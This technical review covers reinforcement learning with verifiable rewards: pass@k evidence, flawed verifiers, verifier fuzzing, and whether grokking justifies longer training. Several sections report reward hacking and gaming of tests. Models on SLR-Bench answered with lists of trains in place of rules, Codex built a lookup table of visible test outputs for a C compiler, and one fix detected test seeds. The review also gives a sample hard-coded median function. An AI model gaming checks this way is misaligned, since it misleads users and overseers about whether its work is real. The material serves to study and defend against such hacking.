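*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.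 In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, so pass@1 is 5% and pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

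Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds only solutions the base model could already produce. As further evidence, they found that a base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

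Wen and colleagues object that lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME competition are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but when the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

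Guessing doesn't explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved at all, 24 of 25 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. These samples are small. Wen and colleagues graded far more answers, but they used an 8B model as the grader. They checked some of its verdicts by hand, but acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this grader finds no error.

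Programming is a better test because guesses rarely pass every test case, but the results also conflict. Wen and colleagues found that one RLVR-trained model kept solving more problems than its starting model on most versions of a programming benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for two other programming models. RLVR therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve in some training runs but not in others.

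The puzzle-language experiment shows that it can, at least as measured by 128 attempts, though only with partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reported gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Before reinforcement learning, that method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training only on hard problems led to gains on previously unsolved ones, but performance on easier ones fell.

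The evidence supports a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim, but not a general limit: ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model produce its existing solutions more often. As with *DeepSeekMath*, the pattern doesn't show that the model has memorized answers.

### Ways to make success more common

Taking more rollouts is the simplest option, but at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an even chance of at least one success requires about 700 rollouts. Lucky guesses also increase proportionally. Where possible, it makes sense to first require an answer that is harder to guess, such as the selected rows instead of their number.

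Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can solve a whole problem, but the model may learn only how to earn that credit. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the sorting step in activity scheduling, accuracy fell to nearly 0% because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. The model could still recover if they switched to rewarding the right answer after 10 updates, but after 30 it no longer improved, even on the training problems. Sun and colleagues succeeded by using partial credit as a warm-up before switching to a reward for complete solutions. The warm-up should therefore be short, and progress should be judged by the share of complete solutions.

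**A curriculum** starts with easier problems, but they have to exercise the right skill. Sun and colleagues tested two curricula for their main puzzle family. Both began with the same basic puzzles, then moved to different families of similar difficulty. The model achieved near-complete success on the main family after practising matching repeated colour patterns, but not after practising reading the colours as binary numbers and comparing them.

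Hints can serve the same purpose. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the start of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that excerpt to reach a chosen success rate. When *MagicBeanStalk* added a simpler subproblem to the prompt, a model solved 78 of 98 hard problems at least once, after previously solving none. But the model may come to depend on hints, so only its success without them shows what it has learned.

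The Qwen2.5-Math study of very hard problems reversed them by giving the answer and asking for one of the numbers in the original question. Training on the reversed problems raised the average score across the five tests from 30.9% to 36.9%, about the same as training on the full set. Because the reversed problems contain the original answers, the original problems are no longer a fair test of the model.

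**Replay** saves successful rollouts and reuses them when the same problem returns. Sun and colleagues added up to three recent successes to each group. Success jumped earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. In their task, a saved program had passed every test, so it was unlikely to be correct by chance. With short numerical answers, most of the saved rollouts for a hard problem could be lucky guesses, and replay would reinforce the same guess each time. Replay would also remove the main obstacle to storing answers through RLVR, the need for the model to produce a rare answer again before training can reinforce it again. Replay is therefore safest when guesses are unlikely to pass the verifier, and it needs a check on held-out problems.

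## Writing a verifier that a list of answers cannot pass

If the verifier accepts lookup tables as answers, held-out problems and the training record do little to reveal that a model is writing them, so the verifier has to check something more.

### Red cars and eastbound trains

Helff and colleagues found such tables in models' answers to SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic tasks about trains. Each task describes some trains and their cars, gives each train's direction, and asks for a short rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In a two-train example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. Models answer in a logic-programming language, but in English two possible answers are:

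1. A train is eastbound if it has a red car.
2. Train0 is eastbound, and train1 is westbound.

The verifier applies the answer to the trains in the task and compares the result with the given directions. Both answers pass. The second can't classify a third train and lacks the pattern in the trains' attributes that the prompt explicitly requires, but the verifier doesn't check for either problem.

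On a larger task, GPT-5-mini listed ten eastbound trains by name. An answer from GPT-5 was harder to recognize as a list because it had the form of a rule, which classified a train as eastbound if it had the car named car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car also identifies the train.

### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues tell rules from lists by checking each answer twice, first on the original task and then on a copy that renames every train and car. The copy keeps colours and other attributes the same, and the model answers only once. In the two-train example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2.

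| Answer | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car and t2 does not |
| Train0 is eastbound, and train1 is westbound | Passes | Fails, because the list doesn't mention t1 |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Passes | Fails, because no car has that name any more |

A correct rule about attributes passes both checks because renaming doesn't change the facts it uses. An answer that passes only the first check depends on particular names, and Helff and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

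The renaming test can still miss a list that identifies trains by description. Suppose an answer classifies a train as eastbound if it has one red and two green cars, or if it has a long blue car with three loads, and each description fits only one train. This answer still just lists the examples, but it passes the renaming test. Catching it requires testing on new trains, so the counts below may be too low.

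### Which models wrote lists

SLR-Bench has 20 levels of difficulty with 50 tasks each. The last column counts only answers that also pass after renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Correct on levels 16–20, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8 |
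| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0–14 |

In total, Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. For GPT-5-mini, they report 0, 32 and 84 as reasoning effort rises from low to high. (Some of these totals differ by one from the breakdown in the table.)

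GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect that one model. On the five hardest levels, it found a real rule for 3% of the tasks and gave a shortcut for another 74%. A verifier that checked only the given examples would have scored it at 77%.

Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into finding shortcuts. But GPT-5-mini's rate of real solutions on the hardest levels also rose with effort, from 8% to 44%, so the extra computation helped it find both shortcuts and real solutions.

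The eight models without RLVR, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, wrote no lists. They also solved few of the hardest tasks, but that doesn't explain the absence of lists, since GPT-5-nano solved few of them too and wrote lists for most of the rest. The comparison is still weak evidence about RLVR, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, and Helff and colleagues had to presume which had gone through RLVR. Also, about half of the Ministral models' answers were not valid in the required language.

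The open Olmo models show that RLVR does not always lead to lists, since neither Olmo 3 model wrote any. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, wrote 13. That fits the idea that models write lists more often with more training, but the evidence is only one pair of models and 13 answers.

### Two runs that differed only in the verifier

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7B Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, starting from a version that had not yet gone through RLVR. The only difference was that one copy earned its reward on the original tasks and the other on the renamed ones.

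In the first run, the model's scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Then the original-task score kept rising while the renamed-task score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

This experiment is much better evidence than the comparison between models, because the training is known and only the verifier changed. The finished Olmo 3 7B had also gone through RLVR and wrote no lists, so the cause seems to be the flawed verifier rather than RLVR in general. But the experiment covers only one run per verifier, one small model and one kind of task. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in other domains, such as mathematics.

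### Stored outputs for visible tests

The same shortcut exists in programming. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the prompt shows three tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 2, [4, 10] should give 7, and [5] should give 5. This function passes all three:

```python
def median(numbers):
    answers = {(1, 2, 3): 2, (4, 10): 7, (5,): 5}
    return answers[tuple(numbers)]
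```

A median function that only stores the answers to the three visible tests would fail a hidden test with [8, 6, 7], whose median is 7. The same test would also catch a function that picks the middle of the list without sorting it first. That function is an honest mistake, and it passes the visible tests only because all three lists happen to be in order. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on tests, therefore doesn't treat failing hidden tests as proof of cheating. A monitor also reads the code and looks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed return values.

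Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report a far larger table in *SpecBench*. They asked coding agents to build 30 substantial programs and showed them only some of the tests. When the task was to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Codex's program looked up each test in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

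Codex had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that ran the agent compared only visible scores, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table. No training took place, but a reward based on the same tests would also favour the table.

Lookup tables like this were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Among other failures, it couldn't group records by a column that came from joining two tables.

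Hard-coded answers also get into training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined recorded coding sessions that developers had used for SFT because the resulting code passed its tests. A language-model reviewer judged that 60 of the 873 sessions (6.9%) had produced a wrong fix. One of these fixes recognized the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

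Such shortcuts don't always get past the verifier. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in a model's coding attempts, and it flagged 30% of them for overfitting to visible tests. The verifier accepted 51.6% of these flagged attempts, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. However, the model may have overfitted more often on hard tasks, which would also lower the acceptance rate for flagged attempts.

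### Training on tests that let wrong programs through

A test suite is leaky if it accepts some wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether training on such a suite harms a model. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one version and from a separate suite of about 105 tests per task in the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and scored both on held-out tasks using the larger kind of suite.

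The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed held-out accuracy, where the model trained on the larger suite finished 0.20 points ahead. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The original tests did reward bad code. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test that rejected correct code. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite did not grow during training, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test on one of those models was too weak to rule out a modest increase.

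Zhang found no signs of hard-coded tests. For the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that the leaky tests rewarded. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing bugs without teaching the models to exploit the tests.

A flawed verifier did much more harm in the train tasks because a list of trains passes whatever the hidden rule is, so a model that learns to list trains is rewarded on every task. A bug that passes three tests for one Python function usually doesn't help with the next function. *Checking the Checkers* makes a similar distinction between errors that a model can learn to trigger and errors that it can't. It cites an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared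 with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Zhang's result covers small models, short tasks and fairly short runs, but a larger study suggests the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9B model on 512 tasks from real software projects, with and without 493 extra tests on 143 of the tasks. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had passed before. With them, the training reward on those tasks was 13 points lower, but held-out accuracy didn't change detectably. The held-out benchmarks' tests also let some wrong fixes pass, so they could have missed an improvement.

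### Fuzzing the verifier before training

Fuzzing means giving a program many unusual inputs to find its faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before training begins. A script generates answers known to be right or wrong and passes them to the verifier and to a stricter version. Wrong answers that only the original verifier accepts show where it needs another check.

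Ray tested verifiers with deliberate bugs. One code verifier ran only the visible tests and allowed programs to print the expected text instead of returning the value. It accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, including some with hard-coded answers. Requiring the function to return the value reduced that to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. A mathematics verifier that took the first number in the text accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28.

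Those zeros and reductions apply only to bugs that Ray had thought of. Ray also didn't train a language model, but in 94 of 100 trials, a simple search over prepared answers needed at most two tries to find one that fooled the mathematics verifier.

A low error rate can also mislead. One existing validator accepted none of Ray's 80 wrong answers, but only because it couldn't process any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include the number of answers the verifier could process.

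Fuzzing should cover correct answers too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer in ways that keep it correct and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. This needs no human labelling and runs on an ordinary processor. According to *Checking the Checkers*, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted only 53.8% to 95.2% of such rewrites.

Prepared answers may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. Zhang instead sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. The count predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would have removed about half of the cases. The method requires a second, stricter suite, which many datasets lack.

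### What hidden tests, fresh inputs and renaming cost

Hidden tests are the most direct defence against hard-coding, since a model can't copy cases it hasn't seen. Showing the model more tests is a poor substitute. In *SpecBench*, doing so cut the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests from 35 points to 9 for a database but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

The main problem with hidden tests is that many reject correct programs. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong fixes, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a similar problem that arose when developers strengthened a 500-task benchmark. The new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference solution, and the developers had to revise or remove them.

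Tests from real projects have the same fault. Zhang, Xu and colleagues judged that 55% of 2,001 tasks had a hidden test that rejected correct fixes. One task required a warning message without specifying its wording, but the test accepted only the exact sentence from the original project. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning, but only two passed, and both had reproduced that sentence. A test like this favours a model that remembers the project's code, so training on it can encourage recall.

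Tests that reject correct fixes also make tasks look harder than they are. In the original training set, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones raised held-out scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. In this study, dealing with these faulty tests helped more than adding tests to catch wrong fixes.

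It makes sense to run every new test on the reference solution and on several different correct ones. This can be cheap. Rajan's repair program, which ran each test on the reference solution first, cost $3.60 in model usage for 11 tasks. Careful human repair takes far more work and doesn't catch everything. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then asked a language model to cheat on 100 of the remaining tasks, and on 23 of them it wrote a wrong program that passed the tests. One of these programs was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

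Generating new inputs for each run is a stronger check than using a fixed set of hidden tests. It would also catch a list that describes trains by their attributes. But the verifier needs a trusted program or rule to compute the right outputs, and a generator that produces only valid inputs. It also has to change its random seed, or a program could detect the seed, as one did in Rajan's data. New cases add some noise to the reward, since a slightly wrong program may pass one time and fail the next.

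Testing on fresh inputs can also be unfair when the task gives few examples. In the two-train task, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit. A new train with only a green car satisfies the second rule but not the first, and nothing in the task shows which rule is right. The visible examples therefore have to narrow down the rule before the verifier can fairly test it on new trains.

Renaming avoids this problem because it keeps the same examples. It needs no new labels or rollouts, only a second check of an answer the model has already given. But it works only where names don't affect the answer. Changing the numbers in an addition problem can change the sum, so the model has to solve the altered problem from scratch.

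## Deciding whether longer training will turn memorized answers into an algorithm

When a model keeps improving on its training problems but not on held-out ones, the obvious choice is to stop training. The main argument for continuing is grokking, seen in some experiments where small neural networks memorized their training examples, failed on unseen ones for a very long time, and then learned the general rule. A run that looks overfitted might only need more time if RLVR can work the same way, which depends on what causes grokking.

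### A late jump in small networks

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill the gaps in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The network trained on half of the possible equations and had to answer the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had only the equations from which to learn how the numbers relate.

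After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all the training equations correctly. Its accuracy on equations it hadn't seen barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000.

The delay depended on the amount of data. With many training equations, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together. With fewer equations, the delay grew quickly. For one operation, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. On some operations, the network never generalized during training. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it had only memorized its examples after 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

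### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After grokking, it computed a + b as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle. For the number a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
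2. It adds the angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. Since 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 150 and 37 end up at the same angle.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these values for the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

One circle would not be enough, because with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five circles count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

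When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance. Removing everything else slightly improved its performance. They could therefore follow the algorithm during training by deleting the five frequencies and measuring how well the network still did on its training examples, since the deletion would disable the algorithm but leave memorized answers mostly intact.

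| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The network fitted the training examples without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It came to depend on the five frequencies, and its weights shrank, but the results on training and test examples hardly changed |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | It lost the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped |

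The algorithm therefore formed well before the jump, while the accuracy curves were flat. A flat curve on unseen examples doesn't prove that nothing is changing, which is the best reason not to rule out a late improvement.

### Why weight decay can favour the algorithm

These networks learned from the right answers directly, as in SFT. With weight decay, training minimizes

loss = average of −ln p(right answer) + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

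The constant α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. More confidence requires larger outputs, which usually require larger weights, and the second term penalizes larger weights. Training therefore favours mechanisms that produce large outputs from small weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this is why the algorithm eventually replaces the lookup table. The table needs more weight for every example added to it, while the algorithm handles new examples without any change. The table therefore needs less weight than the algorithm when there are few examples and more when there are many, and the two need the same amount at a critical dataset size. The comparison of description lengths in bits led to a similar crossover. The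 algorithm takes over only after a delay because the network learns the table faster. In a simplified simulation, the delay disappeared when both solutions developed at the same speed, and the algorithm never took over when it needed more weight than the table.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the algorithm did not.

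They also took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on only part of its data. Below a certain amount of data, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero. This threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Of 200 runs near the threshold, with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, one of them at 83% accuracy.

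Grokking is therefore a poor reason to train longer on a very small set. If the set is below the critical size, more training favours the lookup table and can even destroy an algorithm the network already has.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, whereas the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without some form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also exerts a weaker pressure of this kind.

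### Newer explanations of the delay

Work from 2026 mostly supports the idea that weight size matters. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay between memorizing and generalizing to the ratio of the network's weight size at those two points. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked. On another task, deciding whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on, the weights ended up larger than they had been earlier, and the network learned the rule without a delay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a study by Manir and Rupa in which regularization and the training method mattered more than the network's design.

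Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, dispute that memorization has to precede grokking. They used tiny linear networks, which couldn't memorize their noisy training data, and deliberately started them in a poor solution. In one experiment, the network stayed there for about 1,500 epochs until random variation between training batches pushed it out and its test error suddenly fell. In this account, regularization helps create the trap, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially as the learning rate falls or the batches get larger.

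The experiment shows that a grokking-like curve can have another cause. But Ersoy and Wiesner built the trap into the experiment, so the result doesn't establish what delayed generalization in the networks that learned modular arithmetic.

Grokking is also much less dramatic outside such tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with images, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual setup, and the effect was relatively weak.

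### Does RLVR meet these conditions?

A network can grok in the original sense only after it has fitted its training set, and many RLVR runs never get that far. Unlike SFT, which lets a large enough network memorize every answer it is given, RLVR can't teach a model an answer that it never samples.

If the model does fit its training problems, GRPO soon provides little training signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) traces the stall to the advantage formula, which gives zero when all rollouts for a problem are correct. With eight rollouts per group, a model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all eight right in 92% of groups. The loss in the grokking experiments, by contrast, rewards greater confidence at every step, even on examples the network already gets right. GRPO mostly lacks this continuing pressure, which gradually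 shifts the network in those experiments from the lookup table to the algorithm.

Weight decay is also far too weak in a typical run. In their grokking experiment, Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink every weight by 0.1% per update. The 20-epoch run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a peak learning rate of 0.000001 and made about 1,120 updates. Even with a weight decay of 1, the whole run would have shrunk the weights by at most 0.11%, about as much as one update in the grokking experiment.

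Some RLVR runs instead penalize drift from the base model. Power and colleagues found that pulling the weights back towards their starting values also helped, though less than pulling them towards zero, but their networks started from random weights. Staying close to a pretrained model favours whatever that model already does, which could be using a sound method or recalling an answer.

Starting from a pretrained model also makes a sudden jump less likely. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation needs two distinct groups of solutions, one that the network learns quickly but with large weights and another that it learns slowly but with small weights, with nothing in between. A language model has many partial methods and heuristics in between, so it should improve more gradually. It may not need to memorize answers first, because RLVR can reinforce a working method as soon as the model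 samples it.

None of this proves that grokking is impossible in RLVR. It does mean that the small-network results are weak grounds for expecting it.

### Late gains under RLVR

Sun and colleagues saw a late jump in training reward on puzzle programs. Before the jump, the model was still failing its training problems, so it had no memorized answers to replace with an algorithm. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of how such jumps, and the plateaus before them, arise during RLVR.

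*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports late gains that are closer to grokking, since they came after the model had already fitted its one problem. But weight decay made no difference to these gains.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured how much models improve after fitting their training problems. They trained several models on only eight problems and compared the test gains before and after the saturation step, when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum.

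| Model and test | Saturation step | Gain before it (points) | Largest further gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 55 | 10.8 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graph puzzles | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, graph puzzles | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came before saturation. Gains after saturation were larger on graph puzzles, but the last column uses the best later checkpoint, which biases its figures upward. The 8B Llama model also reached saturation so early that "after" covers most of its training. On a second graph test, the Llama model gained only 1.8 points before saturation and 1.0 after.

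The smaller Llama model seems to have memorized many of its answers. A language-model judge found that the reasoning behind its correct answers often didn't support them. In a separate test with 2,048 mathematics problems, Rahman and colleagues replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. The model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers they replaced, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. It already sampled these wrong answers often, and RLVR stores such answers most easily.

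Changing the starting model helped when more training did not. Rahman and colleagues continued pretraining a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then used SFT on worked reasoning. The resulting model kept improving for longer under RLVR and did better on the tests, even with only eight training problems. SFT on final solutions alone did not have this effect with so few problems.

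These runs can't rule out a jump in generalization much later in training. Power and colleagues' network took about 1,000 times as long to generalize as to fit its training set. At that ratio, a model that saturated at step 55 would need about 55,000 steps to generalize. That possibility is a reason to run a separate experiment, but it doesn't give much reason to extend an ordinary run.

### Twenty epochs on the same problems

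When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, success on the roughly 7,500 training problems kept rising after epoch 5, to 77%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%.

By the end, most of the training was on problems the model could already solve. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight had risen from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The base model's pass@256 was 79.7%.

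Pass@256 can fall in this way because most updates can't raise it. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. At p = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so further training on the problem can make the model more reliable but can't add the problem to those the model can solve.

To test this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such groups, but their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes it less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the two harder benchmarks. Stored answers can't explain the gain, since these updates never rewarded a correct answer. Training only on problems with more successes led to larger declines.

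Some of the apparent gains and losses are luck, because a model may solve a very hard problem once in 256 attempts and then not again, but the losses are better established than the gains. The base model failed 265 problems on three benchmarks in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but only 27 at least twice and three at least five times. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of the 265. It also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

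Stopping early kept more of the base model's range but had a drawback. The next table shows a variant of the method that gives less weight to correct answers.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1, % | OlympiadBench pass@256, % | Minerva pass@1, % | Minerva pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 37.3 | 74.9 | 37.6 | 78.3 |
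| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |

Here pass@1 still rose by 2 to 3 points after epoch 5, so the extra training was still useful for someone who needs one good answer. The study covers one 7B model and one training set, with a single run per method. It isn't a test of grokking, since the model never came close to fitting all its training problems. In this study, 15 more epochs produced no late jump and made the model worse at finding rare solutions.

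### Reward gains that do not carry over

A model can overfit even while its test accuracy looks good. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that, every ten steps, kept only the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix, discarded the rest, and continued training from there. Each pattern is the product of one column and one row of numbers, and the patterns add up to the full change.

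Ordinary GRPO achieved much higher training rewards but only slightly better test accuracy with both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting, because much of the update raised the training reward without a matching gain in test accuracy.

This is consistent with the model storing answers but doesn't prove it. Stored answers can raise the reward only on problems that come up again, so the explanation depends on how often the run repeated its problems. The discarded patterns also held more than stored answers, since the version without them did markedly worse on a safety test. When Ye and colleagues removed the same kind of patterns from five finished models, most got worse at following instructions and answering general knowledge questions. The researchers therefore don't recommend the procedure as a training method.

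### When to stop, and what to plot

The training reward alone is not enough to decide. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) lists four problems that it can't tell apart: a growing gap between training and test results, groups without a usable advantage, a model concentrating on ever fewer outputs, and unstable training. It makes sense to plot:

1. Success on the training problems and accuracy on held-out ones, with the same prompt, sampling settings and marking program. Otherwise the gap may come from the measurement.
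2. Held-out pass@k for one large k, such as 64 or 256. This is expensive, so once every few epochs is enough.
3. The shares of groups in which all, some or none of the rollouts are correct.
4. The entropy of the model's outputs.
5. The size of the updates, because a sudden spike can explain a drop that has nothing to do with memorization.

A simple rule is to stop training when held-out accuracy has not clearly beaten its previous best for three epochs, and to use the best checkpoint. Under this rule, the 20-epoch run would have ended around epoch 8. Small gains may be noise, because with one answer to each of 500 problems, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of 2 points. Sampling several answers per problem makes the comparison between checkpoints more precise. Picking the best checkpoint favours those that scored well by chance, so the final score should come from a different set of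 problems.

| Training success | Held-out accuracy | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Continue |
| Rising | Flat or falling | Stop, since the gain is confined to the practised problems |
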